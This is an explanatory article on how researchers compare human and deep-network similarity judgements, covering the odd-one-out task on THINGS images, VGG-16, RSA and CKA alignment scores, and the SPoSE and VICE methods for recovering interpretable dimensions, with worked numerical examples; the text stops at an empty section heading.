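# Representational alignment between humans and deep networks: similar judgements, different underlying dimensions

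## Representations, similarity judgements and the odd-one-out task

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems encode the same things in similar ways. Here the systems are people and deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition. A representation is the pattern of internal values by which a person or a network encodes an image. Given photographs of a cat, a dog and a hammer, most people will pick the hammer as the odd one out, and a simple calculation on a network's internal values will probably give the same answer. The person may have grouped the cat and the dog because both are animals, whereas the values they share in the network may have more to do with fur, or with the sofas and lawns where people photograph their pets.

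A person and a network can agree about similarity while using different properties. With the three photographs above, grouping by animals and grouping by fur both leave out the hammer, so the choice doesn't reveal which property was used. If a frog replaced the cat, the two groupings might differ. Neuroscientists who use networks as models of human vision need to know which property a network uses, since a model that reaches the right answer in a different way explains less. This also matters to engineers, because two strategies that agree on ordinary images can diverge on unusual ones. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared human choices of this kind with a network's and found that a sizeable fraction of the matching choices involved strongly different representations.

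### Deep networks and VGG-16

A deep network computes its output in a series of stages called layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. Each layer consists of many units. A unit takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple fixed function to it, and the result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights by running through many labelled images and gradually adjusting the weights to reduce errors at the final layer. What a unit responds to is a by-product of this process, so it can be hard to say what its activation represents.

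Mahner and colleagues concentrated on VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with sixteen layers of trainable weights. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that include animals, everyday objects and scenes, and its last layer gives one score for each class. They chose the penultimate layer, the one just before the last, because it lies closest to the network's output and corresponded best to human judgements. This layer has 4,096 units, so it represents each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers. None of the numbers are negative, because the function at the end of the layer turns negative values into zeros.

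VGG-16 is old and many later networks classify images better, but it remains common in vision science, where earlier work found that it corresponds well to human behaviour and to recordings of brain activity. It was trained on ImageNet, which contains a great many dogs and has no category for persons, as Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) point out in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. The distinctions that were useful in training are therefore not always the ones that matter to people in daily life.

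### Why psychologists ask about similarity

A researcher can read out a network's representation of a dog photograph directly, for example as a list of 4,096 activations, but brain recordings give only part of a person's representation. Psychologists have long inferred people's representations from similarity judgements instead, reasoning that if people treat two objects as alike, their representations of the two should be alike in whatever respects they are using. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, name multidimensional scaling as the most famous method of this kind and trace it to a 1962 paper by Roger Shepard. The method places objects as points in a space, with more similar objects closer together. The axes of this space are candidate dimensions, where a dimension is a single quantity, such as size, on which every object has a value.

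Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned the geometry. He described an object as a collection of features and treated similarity as a matter of matching them. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of a and b, f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights. When α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

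It is less clear how often people's judgements are asymmetric in this way. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's finding to a more varied set of stimuli and found no reliable asymmetry. In a second experiment, some kinds of comparison were asymmetric, but similarity ratings were not. This matters little for the odd-one-out task, which treats every comparison as symmetric.

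Tversky's other objection, that similarity depends on which other objects are present, matters much more. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) examines his principle about the features people use to sort several objects into groups. He described how a third alternative can change which of two others seems closer to a target. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) investigated the source of that effect and also reported that people reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A, which is impossible if the distances between objects are fixed.

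According to *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that geometric distances can still agree very well with human similarity judgements if each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. For example, a dog and a horse-drawn cart are close together when most of the weight is on the presence of an animal, but far apart when it is on transport.

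### The odd-one-out task and the THINGS data

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and chooses the one least like the other two. The choice also identifies the remaining two images as the most similar of the three possible pairs. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for preferring this task to a rating scale: people don't have to agree on what "five out of seven" means, and they don't need conscious access to how similar two things seem to them. But each trial yields very little information, so the method needs a great many trials.

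In the odd-one-out task, whether people group two images together can depend on the third. Born and colleagues give the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The cart can go with the dog, since both pictures contain an animal, or with the canoe, since both show a vehicle. Their version of the task adds a fourth picture as a reference, and when this was a deer, the human choice was to leave out the canoe. The ordinary task has no reference picture, so the third image supplies the context. The dog and the cart will probably stay together if the third image is a teaspoon, but they may not if it is a canoe. Researchers therefore define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together, averaged over all the objects that could appear as the third. A table of these values for every pair is a similarity matrix. Averaging gives each pair one stable number,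 but it mixes occasions on which people may have relied on quite different properties.

The images come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object, from animals and foods to tools and body parts, each with a common English name. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices on one photograph of each object. By 2023 the collection had grown to 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 people, whom Hebart and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This total excludes about 15% of the trials, which they discarded because the workers had answered too fast, too repetitively, or with inconsistent details about themselves. The instructions told people to focus on the object but did not suggest what should make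 it odd. Half of the answers took less than three seconds.

There are 1.06 billion ways to draw three objects from 1,854, so 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. Pairs are covered much better, because Hebart and colleagues selected the triplets so that every pair of objects appeared about equally often, eight times on average. This breadth is the main attraction of the data. The data are limited in that the objects follow the vocabulary of American English and each is represented by a single photograph, so "dog" in the human data means one particular picture of a dog.

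### How far people agree with one another

Random guessing matches another person's choice one time in three. The best score any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, is well below 100% because people disagree with each other. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the odd one out is obvious among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not among a knife, a table and a candelabra.

Avitan and Golan estimated it from 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people. For each triplet, they left out one person's answer and checked whether it matched the most common answer among the rest. They repeated this for every person and averaged the results over all triplets. The predictions were correct 67.8% of the time. For example, if 20 of 30 people reject the knife, eight the table and two the candelabra, the most common answer among any 29 of them is still the knife, so the prediction is right for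 20 people and wrong for 10.

Other estimates are similar. Hebart and colleagues took the share of people who gave the most common answer to each triplet, and obtained values between 67.67% and 68.91% on three separate sets of 1,000 triplets. They note that this slightly overstates the ceiling, because it always counts whichever answer won in that sample. Avitan and Golan's method, if anything, understates it. When 30 people split 15 to 15, removing one person leaves that person's side in the minority, so the prediction fails for everyone and the triplet scores zero, whereas Hebart and colleagues' method would give 50%. The two methods lean in opposite directions but differ by at most about one percentage point, which is a good reason to trust the figure.

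The ceiling applies to a model that gives the same answer for everyone. Individuals are more consistent with themselves than with each other. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, the two answers agreed 86.34% of the time. The two presentations were only 16 to 20 trials apart, and some people may have remembered their first answer, so Hebart and colleagues regard this number as an upper bound. Even so, a fair part of the apparent noise in the pooled data probably comes from consistent differences between people.

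### Giving a network the same test

A network trained to name objects does not output odd-one-out choices, so researchers compute them from its activations. Mahner and colleagues ran each photograph through VGG-16 and recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in its penultimate layer. Three images i, j and k give three lists of activations, z_i, z_j and z_k. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists, calculated by multiplying the two activations of each unit and adding up the products. The odd one out is the image outside the pair with the largest dot product.

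Suppose a network has three units, with activations (3, 1, 0) for a cat, (2, 2, 0) for a dog and (0, 1, 3) for a hammer. The dot product is 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 for cat and dog, 1 for cat and hammer, and 2 for dog and hammer. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the hammer is the odd one out. The first unit contributes 6 of the 8, but the result would be the same whether that unit responded to animals, fur or photographs taken indoors. The choice reveals which pair has the largest dot product, but not how much each unit contributed to it.

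Simulating choices takes little computation, so researchers can collect more data from a network than from people. Mahner and colleagues used 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS object, and simulated choices for 20 million random triplets out of more than two trillion possible ones. Studies differ in how they compute similarity. A dot product grows with the overall size of the activations, so an image that strongly activates many units will tend to look similar to everything. Muttenthaler and colleagues removed this effect by dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two activation vectors. They used the resulting measure, cosine similarity, because it nearly always matched human choices as well as the dot product did, or better.

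The task is only partly the same for people and networks. The rule that determines a network's choice always gives the same answer for a given triplet, whereas people's answers vary. People were also told to focus on the object, but the network's calculation does not exclude the photograph's background.

Avitan and Golan compared the choices of twenty networks with human choices, without adjusting the networks' activations. All twenty scored between chance (33.3%) and the noise ceiling (67.8%). The worst agreed with people on 36.9% of trials and the best, a large image classifier with the newer transformer architecture, on 53.7%. VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, reached 46.8%, about two fifths of the way from chance to the noise ceiling.

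## What an overall alignment score measures

The share of odd-one-out trials on which a network agrees with people is an overall score, a single number for a whole collection of images. Researchers compute such scores in several ways, and two methods can give quite different impressions of the same data. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning.

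*Getting aligned on representational alignment* lists five components that the researcher controls in most studies: the data shown to both systems, the systems themselves, the measurements taken from each, an embedding for each system (a table that gives every object a list of numbers), and an alignment function that turns the two embeddings into a score. Changing any of these can change the score, so there is no single answer to how well VGG-16 aligns with people. The three measures below differ mainly in the alignment function.

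### Correlating two similarity matrices

A person's judgements and a network's 4,096 activations are different kinds of data, with no obvious way to compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead computes the similarity of every pair of objects within each system, then correlates the two similarity matrices. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses RSA to relate two kinds of brain recording and the layers of a network, all for the same 24 objects. Many studies use distances instead of similarities. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the distance matrix as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises.

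The diagonal of a similarity matrix compares each object with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. Researchers therefore correlate only the upper triangles, which hold n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n objects, or 1,717,731 pairs for the 1,854 THINGS objects. If h_p is the human similarity of pair p, m_p is the network's, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all pairs, the Pearson correlation is:

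r = Σ (h_p − h̄)(m_p − m̄) / √[ Σ (h_p − h̄)² × Σ (m_p − m̄)² ]

This example applies the formula to four objects, using invented numbers that average 0.4 for people and 0.5 for the network.

| Pair | Human | Network | Human minus average | Network minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| hammer–saw | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| cat–hammer | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
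| cat–saw | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| dog–hammer | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| dog–saw | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.37. The squared human deviations add up to 0.52 and the network's to 0.30, so r = 0.37 / √(0.52 × 0.30) = 0.94.

Cat–dog supplies more than half of the 0.37 because it lies far above the average in both systems. Pairs like this affect the correlation most. Swapping the network's values for cat–dog and cat–hammer lowers r from 0.94 to −0.13, but rearranging its values for the four animal–tool pairs in any order leaves r between 0.94 and 0.99. Across those four pairs alone, the two systems' values correlate at −0.71, so the network's finer pattern is roughly the reverse of the human one. The high score comes almost entirely from both systems separating animals from tools.

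Many studies use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each similarity with its rank before correlating. For the same table, it is 0.57. Ranking shrinks the large gap between the two high pairs and the rest, so disagreement among the low pairs counts for more. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only 0.94 would think the network more closely aligned with humans than a reader who saw only 0.57.

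RSA ignores the scale of the similarities, so r would not change if the network's values were all ten times larger or all higher by the same amount. Two systems that use the same properties can also score near zero if they weight those properties differently. Suppose the cat and the hammer are black, and the dog and the saw are white. One system adds 0.8 to a pair's similarity if both are the same kind of thing and 0.2 if they are the same colour, while the other adds 0.2 and 0.8. Their similarity matrices correlate at −0.04.

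### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that researchers mostly use to compare networks with each other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other network's activations for the same images. After subtracting each column's average, compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which contain the dot products for every pair of images. In its simplest, linear form, the measure is:

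CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² ) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

The sums run over every entry of the matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, which ranges from 0 to 1. CKA differs from RSA in keeping the diagonal and in centring the activations instead of subtracting one overall average from the similarities.

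CKA doesn't measure whether individual units in the two networks match. The numerator on the right-hand side of the formula is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit in X and every unit in Y. This sum can be large even if no single unit in X has a counterpart in Y.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that would not change when the space of activations is rotated, since rotation preserves all dot products and distances. For example, a cat at (3, 1) and a dog at (2, 2) have a dot product of 8. Rotating both by 45 degrees takes them to about (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 0), and the dot product is still 8. If the first unit responded only to fur before the rotation, it now responds to a mixture of fur and whatever the second unit encoded. Their measure, CKA, is the same before and after, and so is RSA when it uses dot products or distances. This makes sense for comparing networks,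 because two training runs can arrange the same information differently across their units. It also means neither measure can show whether the individual dimensions match.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the images vary most. For example, two networks might each have two independent directions of variation, with variances of 9 and 1. If the large direction is the same in both and the small ones are unrelated, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, even though a tenth of the variation in each network has no counterpart in the other.

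This weighting helps in some settings. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random starting weights, then tested whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the same layer in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several versions of canonical correlation, an older technique that ignores how much each direction varies. The researchers still call the general problem "ill-defined" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a similarity measure should focus on.

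### Odd-one-out accuracy without fitting

The third measure uses choices directly. For n triplets with one human choice each, odd-one-out accuracy is the share on which the network leaves out the same image:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[network's odd one out = person's odd one out]

The expression in square brackets equals 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they don't. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this zero-shot accuracy because nothing in the calculation is fitted to human data. Linear probing, by contrast, first fits a transformation of the network's features to human choices. Zero-shot accuracy still requires some decisions, such as which layer to use. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed it from each of the last two layers and reported the higher value, which slightly favours those networks.

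The four objects in the table form four triplets. If people always keep their most similar pair together, they agree with the network on all four, so accuracy is 100%. The same table has now given scores of 0.94, 0.57 and 100%.

Accuracy depends only on which of three similarities is the largest. A network that rates cat–dog as barely more similar than cat–hammer gets the same credit as one that rates it far more similar, and the order of the other two pairs doesn't matter. An advantage of this measure is that it requires no assumption about how a network's similarities relate to a human scale.

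### History: the comparisons of 2017 to 2023

In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of modern deep networks with human psychological representations. They collected six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10, and each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings. The network's similarity for a pair was the dot product of its last-hidden-layer activations for the two photographs.

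A version of VGG predicted the ratings best in every set. Peterson and colleagues report its R², the share of variance it explained, which is the square of the correlation. Without any fitting, R² was 0.58 for animals, 0.51 for automobiles, 0.37 for the mixed set, 0.27 for fruits, 0.27 for vegetables, and 0.19 for furniture, corresponding to correlations from about 0.76 down to 0.44. Disagreement among people accounts for only part of the variance left unexplained, since the reliability of the human ratings was 0.90 for animals and 0.65 for furniture.

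A network can score fairly well and still miss much of the structure in human similarity judgements. When Peterson and colleagues plotted the human similarities between animals as points and as a branching tree, the animals formed clear clusters and a sensible taxonomy. The network's similarities produced neither, even though they explained more than half of the variance in the human similarities.

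In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) compared deep networks with simpler explanations of human similarity judgements. Sixteen people each spent an hour arranging 92 object images on a screen so that similar objects were close together. Other volunteers supplied labels, and a further group checked which labels applied to each image. The labels described either visible features, such as "eye", "red" or "curved", or categories, such as "face" or "animal". The researchers turned each set of labels into a similarity model and compared these models with every layer of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, an older network with eight layers.

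They weighted the parts of every model to fit the judgements and tested the weighted model on images held out from the fitting, so these results are not zero-shot. They scored the models with Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation that compares how two systems order every two pairs of objects. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of reversals, divided by the number of comparisons. They chose it because a category model predicts many ties, and Spearman's correlation can score a crude model with many ties higher than the true model.

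In both networks, the last layer explained the judgements best. AlexNet's last layer beat every feature model, and VGG-16's beat all except the one that combined all the features. But every category model beat every layer of both networks, except the model built from very specific categories such as "great dane". VGG-16 explained the judgements no better than AlexNet, although it makes far fewer errors on ImageNet.

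Muttenthaler and colleagues followed up this observation with many more networks and the THINGS odd-one-out choices. The correlation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people was only 0.099. They then compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective (the quantity that training optimises) agreed with people about equally well, and the number of parameters made no visible difference. Changing the objective but not the architecture changed agreement substantially. Among networks trained without labels, for example, those trained to tell different images apart agreed with people more than those trained only to match altered versions of the same image, although the latter were more accurate on ImageNet.

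The training data also mattered. Networks trained on images with captions, or on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, generally agreed better with people, but this was consistent only after linear probing. Training on EcoSet, a collection partly meant to bring networks closer to human perception, gave worse agreement than training on ImageNet. To see whether these patterns depended on the task, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran RSA on two sets of judgements in which people had arranged images on a screen, and found similar results.

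The networks ranked differently depending on which property seemed to explain the human choice in a triplet. On vehicles, the networks trained on captions were among the worst without fitting. On an animal-related property, the networks trained on ImageNet were clearly the worst. A network's overall accuracy therefore depends partly on how many vehicles and animals the test contains.

### Newer vision models

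Newer networks still fall short on the odd-one-out task. Without fitting, even the best of the twenty that Avitan and Golan tested scored well below the noise ceiling.

Models that take both images and text can also rate similarity themselves. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked several of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, to rate the similarity of pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. The 360 photographs covered 30 types of rock and formed 64,620 pairs. People had rated the same rocks in earlier work. Sanders and colleagues averaged the similarities for each pair of rock types and correlated the upper triangles of the resulting matrices.

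Most models agreed strongly with people on this measure. The vision-language models that gave ratings scored highest, followed by CLIP image encoders (networks trained to match images with their captions) and then ordinary image classifiers. Larger models tended to do better. But for single pairs of photographs, the correlations were modest in every model. Sanders and colleagues attributed this to noise, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

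The ranking is hard to compare with the earlier ones. All the images are rocks, so a model can't raise its score by separating broad categories such as animals and tools. The vision-language models rated similarity, as people did, whereas Sanders and colleagues calculated it for the other networks from distances between activations. Some of the difference between the two groups of models may therefore come from how similarity was measured rather than from their representations.

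### From a score to an explanation

Overall scores are useful for ranking models and for testing a stated hypothesis. To rank models, a researcher only needs to compare them using the same images, human data and measure. To test a hypothesis, the researcher works out the similarity matrix it predicts and checks how well that matrix matches the data, as Jozwik and colleagues did with their category labels.

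A score alone does not show why people and a model agree. Mahner and colleagues report a moderate correlation of 0.55 between the similarities for people and for VGG-16, or about 30% of the variance. That shared variance could come from animals, fur, outdoor backgrounds or some mixture of these. Researchers who rely on RSA and those who find it too coarse agree on this limitation. Jozwik and colleagues, including Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped to introduce RSA, note that two models with similar scores may explain different parts of the judgements. Sanders and colleagues object that correlating whole matrices can understate agreement when people and models share dimensions but weight them differently.

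Matching choices are weaker evidence about representations than mismatching ones. Very different representations can produce identical behaviour, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* compares to quicksort and bubblesort producing the same sorted list by different steps. When behaviour differs, either the representations differ or the rule that turns them into behaviour does. If that rule is fixed, as it is when a network's choice always follows the largest similarity, perfect agreement in behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for perfect alignment.

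To find out what a score reflects, researchers have to test rival explanations. Jozwik and colleagues did this by adding the late layers of each network to the category model. The combined model predicted the judgements no better than the category model alone, which suggests that the category labels already contained whatever those layers captured about the judgements. This kind of comparison covers only the explanations researchers include, and it can distinguish them only if they make different predictions for the images used. If all the animals in the set, and no other objects, are furry, a "fur" model and an "animal" model predict the same similarity matrix and get the same score, whichever property people used.

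## Recovering dimensions from similarity judgements

To find the properties behind a similarity matrix, researchers work backwards from the similarities to an embedding that would produce them. Many different embeddings produce the same similarities, so researchers can't tell from the data alone which one is right. Every method for recovering dimensions therefore adds assumptions about what dimensions are like, and its results depend partly on them.

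### Why similarities do not fix the axes

Let W be an embedding with a row for each object and a column for each dimension. If the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their rows, the whole similarity matrix is S = WWᵀ. Now multiply W by a matrix Q that rotates every row by the same angle. Every rotation matrix satisfies QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. So:

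(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ = S

Rotation leaves CKA unchanged for the same reason. The table shows a 45-degree rotation of four objects, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1) and D = (0, 0). The original dimensions are "animal" and "round".

| Object | Animal | Round | New dimension 1 | New dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B: ball | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C: curled-up hedgehog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
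| D: ruler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original dimensions, the hedgehog has a similarity of 1 to both the cat and the ball, the cat and the ball have a similarity of 0, and the ruler has a similarity of 0 to everything. The new dimensions give the same similarities. For the cat and the hedgehog, the calculation is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, and for the cat and the ball it is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The other pairs are also unchanged. However, the first new dimension is "animal minus round" and the second is "animal plus round". Across the four objects, each new dimension correlates with each old one at 0.71 in absolute value, so neither stands for animals or roundness alone. Collecting more similarity judgements wouldn't distinguish the two embeddings, because both predict the same judgements.

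The freedom to rotate the dimensions grows quickly with their number. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, note that rotations and reflections in d dimensions have d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, which is one for two dimensions and 1,176 for 49. Multidimensional scaling, which works from distances, has the same problem. Rebaudo, Llanos and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing*, point out that it fixes the distances but leaves the coordinates free to rotate, reflect or shift.

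### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Conventions can easily make the answer unique. Carrington and colleagues list conditions that leave a single solution for word embeddings, including orthogonal columns (every two columns have a dot product of zero), columns in descending order of size, and a positive first non-zero entry in each column. In the example above, these three conditions select the rotated dimensions, because their columns are orthogonal. The "animal" and "round" columns are not, since the hedgehog is high on both. The solution is unique, but its dimensions mix the two properties. A useful assumption must plausibly describe how properties are distributed over objects.

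Non-negativity, the requirement that no value is below zero, is one such assumption. An object can be more or less round, but it is hard to say what negative roundness would be. Negative values also let dimensions cancel each other out. After the rotation, the cat and the ball share a high value on the second dimension, and their similarity is zero only because they have opposite signs on the first. Non-negativity rules out this rotation because it gives the ball a value of −0.71. It also rules out every other rotation of this example, since the cat and the ball lie on the two axes and any turn gives one of them a negative value. The only change it still allows is swapping the two columns.

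Sparsity is the assumption that most objects have values at or near zero on most dimensions. Mahner and colleagues justify it by observing that only a few properties typically characterise a real object. A hammer, for example, is metal and a tool, but it isn't edible or furry. A common way to encourage sparsity is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the embedding. The penalty is 4 for the original values in the table and 4.24 for the rotated ones, so it favours the original axes.

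Both assumptions succeed here because the cat has only one of the properties and the ball has only the other. If the cat were instead at (1, 0.5) and the ball at (0.5, 1), with the hedgehog still at (1, 1), the points could rotate by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction without any value turning negative, so non-negativity would no longer fix the axes. Sparsity would favour the wrong axes, because the values add up to 5 on the true axes but only to 4.47 after the largest permitted rotation in either direction. A method that minimised the sparsity penalty would therefore return one of these two rotations, in which either the cat or the ball wrongly has just one property.

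Differences between people can also fix the axes. Rebaudo and colleagues describe INDSCAL, a 1970 extension of multidimensional scaling in which everyone shares the same dimensions but weights them differently. In the first example, suppose one person weights both properties equally and another counts roundness twice. For the second person, the similarity of ball and hedgehog is 2 and that of cat and hedgehog is 1. No weighting of the rotated dimensions can reproduce these unequal values. The hedgehog is zero on the first rotated dimension, and the cat and the ball are equal on the second, so the two similarities are always equal. INDSCAL works with distances, but the argument is similar. The method still does not determine the order or the signs of the dimensions.

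Rebaudo and colleagues built on this idea to compare brain responses to four Mandarin tones in 14 Mandarin speakers and 14 English speakers, using a separate matrix of distances for each listener. The THINGS data don't allow a separate matrix for each participant, because the average participant made about 380 choices, far too few to estimate similarities for 1.7 million pairs of objects. The methods used on THINGS therefore pool everyone's choices and rely on non-negativity and sparsity.

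### SPoSE

The 2020 study by Hebart and colleagues used Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), which fits an embedding directly to the odd-one-out choices without first computing a similarity matrix. Zheng, Baker and colleagues first described the method in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), using 1.45 million choices from the same project.

The method starts with random values on more dimensions than it is likely to need, 90 in this case. For each triplet, it computes the dot product S for the three pairs and converts these similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax. The probability that people keep i and j together and reject k is:

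p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model thus allows for disagreement between people, although it can't distinguish this from one person's inconsistency. The third object affects the probabilities because it adds two competing pairs, but it doesn't change how much each dimension counts.

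The method then adjusts the embedding in small steps to minimise

−Σ log p(observed choice) + λ Σ x

where the first sum runs over all triplets and the second over all values x in the embedding, none of which may be negative. The first term falls as the observed choices become more probable. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of λ and kept the one that best predicted a held-out tenth of the choices. After fitting, many dimensions had shrunk until their average value was below 0.02. Discarding these left 49. The median object had non-zero values on 14 of them.

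This embedding predicted 63.7% of choices in a separate test, where the noise ceiling was 67.3%. Zheng and colleagues also collected judgements on every triplet of 48 objects and refitted the embedding without any triplet that contained two of them. The predicted similarities among the 48 objects correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. The refitted embedding had no direct information about pairs of these objects, so it had captured something general about them.

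The L1 penalty tends to merge similar dimensions, which matters for interpreting them. Suppose that "furry" and "four-legged" are separate dimensions and that dogs, cats and horses each have a value of 1 on both. Each pair of animals then has a similarity of 1 + 1 = 2. A single dimension on which each animal has a value of 1.41 gives the same similarity, since 1.41² ≈ 2, but reduces each animal's penalty from 2 to 1.41. The merged dimension fits slightly worse for objects that are furry but not four-legged. If there are few such objects, the lower penalty outweighs the error and the two properties share one dimension. Zheng and colleagues accept this as a possible disadvantage, but argue that dimensions this similar may be impossible to separate with the available data.

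### VICE

Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE) is the successor to SPoSE, and Mahner and colleagues used it for both people and VGG-16 in 2025. It keeps the dot products, the softmax and the non-negative values, but replaces the penalty and the rule for discarding dimensions. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) argue that an L1 penalty strong enough to remove small values can also shrink the large ones too much. They add that SPoSE has an arbitrary cut-off for discarding dimensions and no criterion for when to stop fitting.

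In statistical terms, an L1 penalty on non-negative values amounts to a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that the values follow an exponential distribution. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at the two most important SPoSE dimensions and found a different shape: a narrow spike of values at zero and a broad spread of values above it. VICE builds this shape into a spike-and-slab prior, which mixes two bell curves centred on zero:

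p(x) = π N(x; 0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(x; 0, σ²_slab)

N is the normal distribution, π is the share of values that belong to the spike, and σ_spike is much smaller than σ_slab. The narrow spike pulls irrelevant values towards zero, while the wide slab allows large values. This separates whether a dimension applies to an object from how strongly it applies.

VICE also estimates how certain each value is by fitting a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every object and dimension. At each step it draws a random value from each of these distributions, sets negative values to zero, and computes the choice probabilities as before. It minimises the average of −log p over the observed choices plus a penalty, divided by the number of choices, for how far the fitted distributions depart from the prior. The prior's influence is therefore large when there are few choices and shrinks to almost nothing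 as more are added.

The uncertainty estimates determine which dimensions VICE keeps. A value counts as reliable if its fitted distribution gives at least a 95% probability that it is above zero, after a correction for the large number of values tested. For example, a value with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 counts because the probability is 99%, but with a standard deviation of 0.4 the probability falls to 89% and the value does not count. VICE removes every dimension on which five or fewer objects have a reliable value. Mahner and colleagues started with 150 dimensions and stopped when the number remaining had not changed for 500 passes through the data, or after 1,000 passes at most. This left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

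VICE's new prior improved prediction mainly when data were scarce. With only 5% of an earlier THINGS collection of about 1.5 million choices, SPoSE predicted little better than chance and VICE did much better. On the full collection, their accuracy was practically equal, at 63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE. But across twenty random starts, VICE needed an average of 44 dimensions and SPoSE 52. Embeddings with different numbers of dimensions can therefore predict people's choices equally well, so accuracy can't show which set of dimensions is right.

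Muttenthaler and colleagues also derive a formula for how many choices are needed to guarantee that an embedding will predict new triplets about as well as those it was fitted to. With 1,854 objects, 49 dimensions, values rounded to five levels and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the formula gives about 7.3 million choices, more than THINGS contains. This is a worst-case figure, and in practice both methods predict well with far fewer. Even if the guarantee held, it would cover only the predictions and not the dimensions, since a rotated embedding makes the same predictions.

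### Similarity-based representation factorization

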